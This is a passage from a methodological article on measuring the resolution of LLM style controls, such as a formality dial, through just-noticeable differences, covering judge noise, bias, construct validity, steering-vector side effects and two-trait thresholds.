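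Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated comparisons of six items spaced two just-noticeable differences apart. Unanimous answers pushed the estimated positions too far apart, and discarding those answers left them too close together. Adding a mild assumption that distances are moderate reduced the bias. They also recommend comparing mainly neighbouring items, which are close enough that judges sometimes get their order wrong. Longer distances are then calculated by adding up the short ones, although the errors add up too.

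A model judge also provides the probability it assigns to each answer before choosing. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these probabilities after correcting for position. The fit can then distinguish a confident choice from a marginal one, but a JND based on it is meaningful only if the judge's confidence matches how often it is right.

The scale also gets longer when the judge is less noisy, because its unit is the amount of noise in the comparisons. On the straight-line formality control, settings 0 and 10 are about 1,200 Elo points apart for the original judge and 1,500 for a noiseless one, although the emails are the same. For GPT-4's anger settings, removing judge noise would raise the estimated number of distinguishable steps from 5.4 to about nine. We therefore can't tell which of two controls is finer by comparing Elo ranges from studies that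 used different judges.

### Comparing differences instead of texts

If a control is so consistent that judges order even neighbouring settings perfectly, ordinary comparisons reveal only the order. *Maximum likelihood difference scaling* (MLDS), which Knoblauch and Maloney, in *MLDS*, implement as a software package, avoids this by having observers compare two clearly visible differences. An experimenter might show the judge one pair of emails from settings 1 and 3 and another from settings 4 and 6, then ask which pair differs more in formality. With $\psi$ for an email's position on the scale, the judge picks the second pair when

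$$(\psi_6 - \psi_4) - (\psi_3 - \psi_1) + \varepsilon > 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The method finds the positions that make the judge's answers most likely.

On the S-shaped formality control, the average rises by 6 points between settings 1 and 3 and by 28 between settings 4 and 6, so if the emails vary little, the judge should nearly always pick the second pair as the more different. On the control whose noise grows with the setting, equal steps should look equally large on average, even though the JND is four times larger at the top than at the bottom. MLDS can therefore help us tell whether a JND is large because the trait responds weakly or because the outputs vary a lot.

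MLDS measures how large differences appear, while the JND is the smallest difference a judge can detect, so MLDS doesn't replace it. MLDS also needs up to four texts per trial, all subject to generation noise, whereas a vision experiment can show exactly the same image every time. To reduce the effect of this noise, the experimenter would have to use many emails from each setting or choose emails close to each setting's average.

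## How noise in the judge distorts the measured threshold

A judge can distort the JND of a formality control in several ways. *Random noise* can make a judge give the same email 58 points for formality on one reading and 66 on the next. *Bias* consistently pushes scores in one direction, such as upwards for longer emails. *Lapses*, which are answers unrelated to the emails, keep accuracy below 100% however much the emails differ in formality.

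The table shows each fault added to the straight-line formality control, where formality rises by 6 points per unit and the generation noise has a standard deviation of 8.

| Judge | JND in dial units |
|---|---|
| No faults | 1.3 |
| Random noise of 6 points | 1.6 |
| Random noise of 12 points | 2.3 |
| Noise of 6 points, and a bias that adds 2 points per unit | 1.2 |
| Noise of 6 points, and a bias that removes 2 points per unit | 2.4 |
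| Noise of 6 points, and a random answer in 10% of trials | 1.8 |

Random noise always raises the JND, but bias can raise or lower it. Suppose each unit of the dial makes emails 20 words longer, and the judge adds a point of formality for every ten extra words. The control then looks finer than it is. If each unit made the emails shorter instead, the control would look coarser than it is. A dial that changed only the length would appear to control formality, with a JND of 4.8 units. A judge who marks every email 5 points too low leaves the JND unchanged, because the error cancels when the judge compares two emails.

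Lapses can be common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no readable verdict in about 24% of pilot trials because its answers hit a length limit first. Requiring a fixed answer format almost eliminated the problem. Ayyagari excluded the failed trials. Replacing each one with a guess would have capped accuracy at 88%, which would have raised the JND on the formality control from 1.6 units to 2.2.

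Careless handling can also turn lapses into bias. In one experiment from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the software counted unreadable first-round answers as votes for the first text and did not record how often this happened.

### How repeatable judges are

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models repeat the same judgments 50 times on 29 questions, each with two good answers. The judges picked the better answer and, in separate trials, scored each answer from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of picks went against the majority for that question. About half the questions gave nearly the same result every time, but for each judge, eight of the 29 had more than 20% of picks against the majority.

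Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in scores to judge noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from real differences between texts, was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini. These values imply noise shares of 42% and 23%, both below 44.7%. The pooled 44.7% may therefore include more than noise, such as differences between the two judges.

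These percentages don't apply to other texts. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and both sets averaged more than 9 out of 10, so there was little real variation and noise made up a larger share of the variance. If the same judges scored texts whose quality had a standard deviation of 2 points, noise of 0.6 points would account for only 8% of the variance. To correct a JND, an experimenter needs the judge's noise in points, measured on emails like the ones in the test.

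Both judges were already old, small models when the study appeared. Ayyagari tested more recent ones, though their makers have since released stronger models. Each judge compared ten models' answers to 500 prompts with a reference answer, and repeated each comparison ten times at temperature zero. At that setting a model should always choose the most probable next word, so its output should be identical every time. Two runs still disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the comparisons where Gemini changed its verdict at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Comparisons between emails from neighbouring settings will often be close calls like these.

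Yagubyan measures the share of picks that go against the majority, while Ayyagari measures how often two randomly chosen picks disagree. Ayyagari's measure gives higher numbers for the same judge: if 10% of picks go against the majority, two randomly chosen picks disagree 18% of the time.

A judge's average score can be stable even when its scores for individual answers are noisy. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, had an open OpenAI model score the same 9,045 answers five times for each of three chatbots. The scores for 10% to 14% of the answers varied between runs, yet each chatbot's average moved by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

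### Correcting d′ for random noise

If the judge scores single emails, an experimenter can estimate the judge's random noise and remove its effect from d′.

1. Generate 50 emails at setting 6 and 50 at setting 7, all answering the same request.
2. Have the judge score every email five times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Calculate the variance of the five scores for each email, then average these variances. This is the judge variance, which is 36 on the invented control.
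4. Average each email's five scores, and calculate the variance of these averages within each setting. On the invented control it is 71.2. An average of five scores still contains a fifth of the judge variance, so subtract 7.2. The remaining 64 is the generation variance.
5. Multiply the d′ for single scores by the correction factor:

$$d'_{\text{corrected}} = d'_{\text{observed}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{judge}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{generation}}^2}} = 0.60\sqrt{1 + \frac{36}{64}} = 0.75$$

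The correction raises d′ because it divides the 6-point gap by the generation noise of 8 points instead of the total noise of 10. The JND therefore falls from 1.6 units to 1.3.

Forced choices can give the same factor without any scores. The experimenter shows the judge pairs of different emails from the same setting, and later shows each pair again. A noiseless judge would pick the same email both times, while a judge who guesses would do so half the time. If the judge picks the same email in a proportion $A$ of pairs, has no preference for either position, and all the noise follows bell curves, then

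$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{generation}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{generation}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{judge}}^2} = \sin\!\left[\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

The invented judge would pick the same email in 72% of pairs. For that rate, the formula gives 0.64, so the correction factor is again $1/\sqrt{0.64} = 1.25$.

The correction becomes unreliable when outputs at the same setting barely differ. With 50 emails per setting, the generation variance of 64 has a standard error of about 10, so the factor of 1.25 could plausibly be from 1.22 to 1.29. If the emails' standard deviation were only 2 points, the factor would be 3.2, with a range of 2.7 to 4.0, and most of the corrected d′ would come from the correction.

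Some current models may be this consistent. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 questions ten times each, and used the same five as judges. For GPT-5.2's answers, the generation variance was 0.076 and the leftover judge variance was 0.564, which would make the correction factor 2.9. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimated generation variance was zero, so the factor would be infinite. These scores measured quality rather than tone, and the leftover variance includes each judge's tendency to score particular answers higher or lower, as well as random noise. Even so, for a control this consistent, averaging many readings of each email would be safer than relying on the correction.

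### Errors that repeats can't reveal

A judge looks almost noiseless when its temperature is set to zero. In step 3, the five scores for each email would be nearly identical, the judge variance would be close to zero, and the correction would leave d′ at 0.60.

The judge can still be wrong about individual emails. It might always score one email 6 points too high because of a Latin phrase, and another 6 points too low because it mentions football. Across many emails, these fixed errors spread the scores just as random noise does, which makes the observed d′ too low. Repeated readings of the same email can't reveal them. The same problem exists in part at higher temperatures. If half of the invented judge's variance of 36 came from fixed errors, the procedure would count that half as generation noise and give a corrected d′ of 0.66 instead of 0.75.

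*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) separated these two kinds of error in a test of model judges on student essays. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge, but moved the judges' average severity by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale. A constant severity would cancel out of a just-noticeable difference (JND), but errors about particular texts would not.

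Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of text-specific errors. They asked the same judge several times which of two answers followed an instruction better, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and took a majority vote. Majority voting helps only if the judge makes different mistakes each time. The correlation between errors on repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

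Comparing different judges reveals more of the error than repeating one judge does. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, another old model, repeat each judgment ten times at temperature zero. The standard deviation for a single text was 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. When three models from different companies scored the same texts, the standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221. The variance between judges was therefore about 5 to 17 times the variance across GPT-4o mini's repeated scores. Part of the difference arose because some judges were consistently stricter, but the judges also ranked the texts differently, with average rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68.

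An experimenter can also expose fixed errors by changing details of the instructions that shouldn't matter. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature zero on versions of the same rating instructions with added typos, line breaks or synonyms. They fitted an ordinal model to estimate each text's underlying quality. No judge met their standards for both consistency and reliability on every criterion.

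The criterion closest to tone was how natural a chatbot's reply sounded. Reliability on it ranged from 0.57 to 0.87, where 1 means no error. It rose to between 0.91 and 0.95 on a five-point scale instead of a three-point one, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent improvement. All seven judges were models from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may do better.

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, can handle all of these sources of error together. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to estimate the variance from repeated runs, prompt wording and judge models separately, and then predict how dependable an average would be with more of each. An experimenter testing a formality control could use these predictions to decide whether to collect the next thousand judgments from more repeats or from another judge. The results from MÖVE suggest that another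 judge would usually help more.

### Position, length and self-preference

Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers, and the verdict changed in 32% of pairs for the smallest Qwen3 model and in 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. An experimenter should compare this rate with how often the verdict changes when the judge repeats the comparison in the same order, because random noise can also reverse a close call. On the invented control, a judge with no position preference would reverse its choice between two emails from the same setting 28% of the time.

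To test for a length bias, the researchers added the same harmless filler to answers. The measured bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Even the smaller bias could matter for a formality control, because a more formal email is often longer.

The evidence that judges favour their own writing is less consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B ranked last on their benchmark according to the panel of five judges but tied for first in its own scores, which they describe as consistent with self-preference. However, Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell them apart. On a second benchmark, about mental health support, it ranked itself last. Dalerci and colleagues found no significant self-preference in any of their three judges after accounting for answer quality.

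Self-preference should matter less when testing a formality control than when ranking chatbots, because both emails in a pair normally come from the same model. It could still distort the result if a high setting made the text less like the model's usual writing.

### Testing the judge before the control

*Catch trials* are comparisons in which the experimenter knows the setting doesn't differ. For a formality control, the judge compares two emails written at the same formality setting. A judge who picks the first email in 70% of these trials has a position preference. Collecting answers in both orders can also reveal this preference.

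Catch trials with two copies of the same text are not enough, because a judge can pass them and still prefer one position. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, allowed ties and counted how often judges preferred one of two exact copies. In their main study, two Qwen models never did this in 102 trials, under either of two sets of instructions. In a smaller study, Llama 3.1 8B also called every pair of identical ordinary texts a tie. But when the texts differed in wording and met the same number of requirements, it always chose a winner, and for 58 of the 60 pairs it picked the same position after the texts were swapped. Two different emails from the same setting therefore make a better catch trial than one email shown twice.

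The experimenter also needs pairs with a known difference to find the judge's own threshold. Usami and colleagues made such pairs by having one answer meet one to five more requirements than the other. The three judges in the smaller study picked the better answer 61%, 94% and 100% of the time when the difference was one requirement, and all three were always right when it was five.

For formality, an editor could replace the contractions and slang in one email a few at a time. Because the texts are fixed, there is no generation noise, and the threshold depends only on the judge. The invented judge, with 6 points of random noise, would need a difference of 5.7 points to be right 75% of the time, which is almost a full unit of the dial. If a judge needed 15 points, and it couldn't tell settings 6 and 7 apart, that would not be evidence that the model wrote the same way at both.

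Making the judge stricter can hide real differences. With stricter instructions, one judge tested by Usami and colleagues stopped preferring either of two equally good answers. But its success rate on pairs that differed by one requirement fell from 94% to 50%, because it called many of them ties. Their results can't separate a change in the criterion from a loss of sensitivity. In a forced choice, where ties aren't allowed, the judge would have to use even weak evidence.

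Unrelated judges can give very different thresholds for the same texts. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) compared two ways of writing emotional support messages, using three judges and three readings in each order. One method won 75% of comparisons according to GPT-4o mini, 73% according to GLM-4.5 Air and 56% according to DeepSeek V4 Flash. These rates put the two methods 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 JNDs apart. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, so the experimenter should report each judge's threshold separately.

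Human readers can help decide which judge to trust, but they also disagree with one another. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On one dataset, the best judge's agreement with people was 0.75, while people's agreement with one another was 0.92. On another, the judge's agreement with people was 0.62, and people's agreement with one another was 0.56. Without the human figure, 0.62 would look like a weakness in the judge.

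### Traits that software can count

Some attributes can be scored without a judge. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled how difficult a chatbot's English was for schoolchildren learning the language. To score difficulty, they used software to calculate 11 features, including sentence structure, the number of words and the share of simple words, then scaled each from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The same reply always gets the same score, so the scoring adds no random noise.

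One version of a Qwen model was trained to follow target values for the 11 features, and another to follow the six levels of the Common European Framework, a standard scale of language ability. Each control had six settings. The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate how often the reply from the higher of two settings would get the higher difficulty score.

| Neighbouring settings | Target values for features | Framework levels |
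|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 52% |
| 2 and 3 | 87% | 79% |
| 3 and 4 | 90% | 67% |
| 4 and 5 | 87% | 55% |
| 5 and 6 | 83% | 74% |
| JNDs across the full range | 8.3 | 3.1 |

The feature-based control passes the 75% standard at every step. The other control's two lowest settings are almost the same. Further training on preferred and rejected replies raised the feature-based count to 9.7. All three counts were calculated assuming bell curves. They are probably too low for someone comparing replies to the same request, because the standard deviations include differences between dialogues. The scoring also cuts off extreme feature values, which can shrink the gaps and the scatter at the ends of the range.

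Counting removes random judge noise, but it doesn't guarantee that people notice the same differences. Three language-teaching experts compared all 4,950 possible pairs from a set of 100 replies. The formula's scores correlated at 0.950 with the experts' combined ranking, slightly better than the experts' average correlation with one another (0.935). This is strong evidence that the formula orders a wide range of replies well, but a correlation across a wide range doesn't establish that a learner would notice one of the 8.3 steps. The feature-based model also had an advantage, because its training targets were the same features that make up the score.

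Formality is only partly countable. Software can count contractions or slang, but a sentence can avoid both and still sound casual.

### Whose threshold to report

Removing judge noise is most justified when a study asks what the model can produce. Researchers can compare corrected JNDs between studies that used different judges, as long as the estimates of judge noise include each judge's fixed errors.

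A writing assistant's users are imperfect judges too, like the readers who disagreed about the steered texts in the study by Diallo and colleagues. A slider step that only a noiseless judge can detect is no use to them, so someone choosing a slider for the assistant has good reason to object to a threshold that excludes judge noise.

This objection doesn't justify reporting the uncorrected figure from a model judge, because that figure includes the model's noise, not the reader's. If readers of the invented emails had a noise of 12 points, their JND would be 2.3 units, compared with 1.6 for the model judge and 1.3 for a noiseless one. The full dial would have 4.4 steps for these readers and 7.9 for the noiseless judge.

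An experimenter who wants the readers' threshold can run the forced-choice test with readers. Another option, which needs fewer judgments, is to estimate the readers' noise by having them judge a small set of pairs twice, then use that estimate in the JND formula in place of the model's noise. The readers should resemble the people who will use the control. Han and colleagues went further and asked 50 people who had sought emotional support online to rate replies to their own posts, as well as using psychology-trained raters and model judges.

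## Checking that the difference detected is in the intended trait

If a judge rates longer text as more formal, a dial that changes only length can seem to control formality. Clumsy or incoherent text can mislead a judge in the same way. A small JND would then show that the dial changes the text in small, consistent steps, but not that it gives fine control of formality. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure.

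### A judge who counts contractions

Length is easy to distinguish from formality, but contractions are harder. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality by six features of language, including the absence of contractions such as "don't" and "it's".

A judge that picks the email with fewer contractions as the more formal one will order most ordinary emails correctly, because formal writing contains fewer contractions. But a control that only replaced "don't" with "do not", and left every email opening with "Hey dude", would also get a small JND from this judge.

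Comparing a judge's scores with people's may not reveal that the judge is measuring something other than the intended trait. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), formality scores from GPT-4o mini correlated at 0.62 with human scores on 120 texts, which is about as high as the agreement between people in earlier research (0.5 to 0.7). Scores from a judge that counted contractions might also correlate fairly well with people's, since informal texts usually have more contractions.

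Editing the emails is a better test. On the straight-line formality control, the judge orders emails from settings 6 and 8 correctly 80% of the time. The experimenter can write out every contraction in full and have the judge order the emails again. If accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance, the judge was relying entirely on contractions. If it drops to 70%, the JND for the edited emails is about 2.6 units instead of 1.6, so the control also changes formality in other ways, but sets it less finely than it seemed.

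The experimenter can also write pairs in which the cue and the trait conflict. For example, "We'd be honoured if Your Excellency could attend" is more formal than "Do not be late, dude", even though only the first contains a contraction. A judge who calls the second sentence more formal is relying on contractions to judge formality.

The experimenter should neutralise one cue at a time, because a text without contractions, slang, greetings and long words would have little formality left to judge. A reasonable standard is that the judge can still order the settings whichever cue is neutralised.

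### Setting a second trait

A control can also pass these tests when used alone but fail when the user sets something else at the same time. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) asked three models for text at five levels (0 to 4) of humour, persuasiveness, clarity, politeness, assertiveness and formality. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into prose, with 75 prompts for each task.

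For each prompt, GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers correlated the resulting ranking with the requested levels. They did this with only one trait in the prompt, with a second trait held at a fixed level, and with the second trait's level chosen at random for each text. The table gives the average correlations for humour in text written from structured data. The percentages are rough estimates of how often neighbouring levels would be ranked correctly, assuming evenly spaced levels and scatter that follows a bell curve.

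| Model | Humour alone | Persuasiveness fixed | Persuasiveness random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.73 (69%) | 0.31 (56%) | 0.17 (53%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 (87%) | 0.88 (79%) | 0.79 (72%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.90 (81%) | 0.84 (76%) | 0.81 (73%) |

These correlations are more informative about resolution than correlations between averages would be, because each one comes from ranking single texts. By the same estimate, Llama's five levels of humour span about 2.9 JNDs when humour is the only trait in the prompt and about half a JND when persuasiveness varies at random. Qwen's span falls from 5.3 to 3.7 JNDs. These estimates are probably a little high for a judge who compares two texts once, because each text's rank depended on several comparisons.

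Most of Llama's loss occurred when the requested level of persuasiveness was the same for all five texts, so differences in that level can't explain it. The extra instruction itself seems to have weakened the control over humour. The further loss with random levels is harder to interpret, because Llama may have made the more persuasive texts less funny, or GPT-4.1 may have underrated their humour. Checking GPT-4.1's ratings on texts that people had already rated for both traits would help to separate these explanations.

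All three models are small, so larger ones may do better. But an experimenter who expects people to use two sliders together should measure each JND with the other slider switched on.

### Changes that nobody requested

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) measured what changes besides what was requested when a model rewrites a text. They scored formality, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed rules, and rescaled each score from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and each request is an arrow from the original text to the target.

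The researchers split a model's error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is how far the rewrite falls short of the target or overshoots it, along the direction of the request. *Orthogonality* measures side effects:

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{movement at right angles to the request}}{\text{total movement}}$$

If a user asks for a rewrite that raises formality by 0.3, and the rewrite raises both formality and reading difficulty by 0.3, miscalibration is zero but orthogonality is 0.71. A judge who looked only at formality would call the rewrite perfect. Among the Llama 3 models, the best median orthogonality was 0.718, so even the best model's typical rewrite changed unrequested traits about as much, relative to the requested change, as in this example.

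Formality and reading difficulty were closely linked. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B for harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as requests for harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that followed it.

More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for landing close to the target on these two traits, and its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. After training, side effects were also about equally large for both kinds of request, which the researchers interpret as more independent control. But this was mainly because side effects grew for requests that went with the tendency, where the orthogonality score (lower is better) rose from 0.216 to 0.322. For requests against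 the tendency, the score barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317. Part of the rise may be because the untrained model sometimes copied the original text, which causes no side effects but also doesn't do what the user asked. It did this for 13% of prompts in the main evaluation.

Steering vectors have side effects too. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) steered three models towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 2 on 15 features, including formality, ambiguity and use of evidence. Scores changed significantly in 424 of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and feature. Formality fell in 46% of its tests and rose in 30%, although none of the vectors was meant to affect it.

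Some of these changes were large as well as significant. Ambiguity rose significantly in 94% of its tests, and the change was consistent across answers. Experimenters often check steered text with perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a language model. Perplexity correlated with each of the 15 features at 0.38 or less, so this check can miss changes in those features. Some feature scores also correlated with word count, at up to 0.6, so length may account for part of the changes.

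Adding a second vector to cancel an unwanted change restored the original score in 78% of the cases tested. In each case, a feature had moved from one end of the scale to the other, and the researchers tried increasing strengths of the second vector until one worked. About 93% of the corrected answers kept the intended behaviour, and people who read 484 of the successful corrections found 74% free of defects. A formality slider built this way would need a correction for each side effect, and each correction could introduce new problems.

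Neither study compared neighbouring settings, so the results don't show how much side effects contribute to a JND. An experimenter can find out by calculating d′ between settings 6 and 7 for other traits as well as formality. If d′ is 0.6 for formality and 0.9 for length, the change in length between those settings is easier to detect than the change in formality.

### Comparing the control with a random change

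Steering can also make a text seem more distant or less formal just by disrupting the model. To measure that effect, the experimenter can add a control condition, steering the model in a direction unrelated to the trait, strongly enough to disrupt it equally, and asking the judge the same question.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, did this with a chatbot character meant to be a guarded, intermittently warm texting partner. They wrote eager and guarded replies to eight messages and looked for single neurons in Qwen3.5 4B whose activation differed between the two. They raised the activation of one such neuron while the model wrote. At a dose of 0.3, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation vector at that layer. For comparison, they gave the same dose to three randomly chosen neurons in the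 same layer.

Three model judges, who didn't know which replies were which, rated how distant each one was from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Chosen neuron, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The chosen neuron had a larger effect than any of the random ones, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. But the random neurons also made replies seem more distant, and the most effective one produced 38% to 48% of the chosen neuron's increase, depending on the judge. Without this comparison, all of the increase would have looked like control of distance.

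The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out every other explanation. When asked for 9 times 6, the steered character sometimes replied "Who cares about math", which is distant but could also be a general refusal to engage. A human reviewer blindly compared replies from the chosen neuron with replies from random neurons and found many pairs about equally distant. When the reviewer saw a difference, the reply from the chosen neuron was more distant.

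To apply this to a JND, the experimenter would run the forced-choice test twice, once with the trait's vector and once with random vectors at the same pairs of strengths. Suppose the trait is formality. If the judge picks the text made at the higher strength as more formal 75% of the time with the trait's vector and 50% with random ones, damage to the text is unlikely to explain the result. If the random vectors give 65%, much of the apparent resolution may come from such damage. A prompted scale needs a different control, such as asking the model for different levels of an unrelated quality and having the judge compare formality.

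A random vector of the same length isn't always a fair comparison, because some directions disrupt a model much more than others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched directions by their effect on unrelated prompts instead. They adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's next-word probabilities by about the same amount:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

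KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages it over the prompts. The tested vector was meant to stop Qwen3 14B from telling users what they want to hear. None of 320 random directions equalled its average effect of 4.23, but the strongest 5% had effects of at least 2.35.

Luo and colleagues also tried a control that keeps the original examples but randomly swaps which text in each pair counts as having the trait. Four of these 320 shuffled vectors outperformed the real one. All four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real vector, where 1 means identical directions. A shuffled vector can therefore contain much of the trait it is supposed to lack, so experimenters who use one should report its cosine with the real vector.

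A vector can also have a larger effect than a random direction without being specific to the intended trait. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector built for one task had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, compared with 0.175 for a random direction. But three vectors that were neither random nor built for that task had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. A formality vector should therefore also have to change formality more than vectors for related traits, such as politeness, do.

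Steering in the opposite direction as well is an additional check that takes little extra work. If a trait's score rises both ways, the steering may just be making the text worse. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours and compared 109 chosen settings with random controls. On multiple-choice questions, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while the controls had almost no effect, even when Raj matched them by disruption. In free writing, steering towards flattery raised a judge's flattery score and steering away lowered it, but the score for made-up information rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions.

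### A JND for two traits

Side effects can make a control look finer than it is. Suppose a writing assistant has separate dials for formality and warmth. Each dial raises its own trait by 6 points per unit but lowers the other by 3, and each trait has a total noise of 10 points. A judge who considers only formality needs a change of 1.6 units on the formality dial to tell two emails apart, as before. A judge who can use any difference between the emails needs only 1.4, because the more formal email is also colder.

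With two dials, the JND becomes a region around a point, containing all the changes in setting that a judge can't reliably detect. If $\Delta$ is the pair of changes, $J$ is the table of how much each dial moves each trait, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise in both traits and how it is correlated, then

$$d'^2 = \Delta^{\top} J^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} J\,\Delta$$

for a judge who makes the best use of both traits. The region contains every change for which d′ is below 0.954, and its edge is an ellipse.

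| Change in settings | JND with independent dials | JND with the side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Formality dial alone | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Both dials up | 1.1 each | 2.2 each |
| One dial up, the other down | 1.1 each | 0.7 each |

The region is a circle when the dials are independent. The side effects stretch it into a tilted ellipse, three times as long as it is wide. It is longest in the direction where both dials go up together, because each dial partly cancels the other's effect. A user could easily make an email more formal and colder, but would struggle to make it slightly more formal and slightly warmer.

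The tilt shows that the traits don't vary independently, but it doesn't show why. Each dial might change only its own trait, while emails written at the same setting that happen to be more formal also tend to be warmer. If that correlation in the noise were 0.8, the ellipse would have the same tilt and proportions. Scoring a hundred emails from a single setting on both traits would show whether the noise is correlated.

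Vision scientists have mapped such regions for colour since David MacAdam's work in the 1940s. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2026), eight people saw three blob-like shapes at a time and picked the one with a different colour. The regions grew with distance from grey and tended to be elongated towards it, which a single threshold measured at grey would not have shown.

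The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. Comparing two colours with two coordinates each means varying four quantities, as does comparing two emails with two settings each. Hong and colleagues used 6,000 trials per person at conventional fixed levels to measure thresholds in only one direction at each of 25 colours. With about 6,000 more, chosen adaptively, they mapped the whole plane by assuming that the noise changes smoothly from one colour to the next. The map agreed well with the 25 separate thresholds, with an average correlation of 0.84.

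A model judge could handle 6,000 trials, but at three emails each, they would require generating 18,000 emails. The smoothness assumption is riskier for text because a model may jump from a casual style to a formal one. An experimenter would need to check the map against separate test pairs, as Hong and colleagues did.

Ratings can give an estimate at a single point with less work. The experimenter could generate 100 emails at the chosen pair of settings and 100 at each of the four settings reached by moving one dial up or down, then have the judge score all 500 on both traits. The averages give $J$ and the scatter gives $\Sigma$. This works only if the judge can score the traits separately. If it gives warm emails lower formality scores because they are warm, the estimate will show a tilt that isn't in the text.

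### From emails to stories

A threshold measured on emails may not apply to stories. When Labroo and colleagues asked Gemma for different levels of clarity alone, the correlation was 0.92 for stories, 0.52 for arguments and 0.15 for text written from structured data. By the same estimate as before, neighbouring levels would be in the right order about 84% of the time for stories and 53% for text from structured data. Formality was much more stable across types of text, with correlations for Qwen of 0.98 for stories, 0.99 for arguments and 0.96 for text from structured data.

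Steering vectors can also lose strength in a new context. Raj built vectors for flattery from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. In the nine cases where steering clearly worked on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of the effect carried over. If the formality control's slope fell to 46.5% of its original value in stories and the noise stayed the same, its JND would rise from 1.6 units to 3.4.

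The effect of Chawla and Dhiman's neuron also depended on context. Without the character prompt, a dose of 0.3 lowered the rated warmth of replies to ordinary requests only from 3.28 to 3.06.

An experimenter can report a JND for each context or the distribution of JNDs across contexts. Suppose the formality control has these results on five kinds of request.

| Context | JND | Steps from 0 to 10 |
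|---|---|---|
| Work emails | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| Complaints | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Product descriptions | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Stories | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Recipes | none | 0 |

The developer of an email assistant needs the figures for emails and complaints, not recipes. The developer of a general chatbot can't know what users will ask for, so the distribution is more useful. The median JND is 1.7, but one context in five has no JND. An average JND can't include that context, and leaving it out would make the control look better than it is. The average number of steps can include it as a zero, which gives 4.7. Any summary should weight the contexts by how often users need them.

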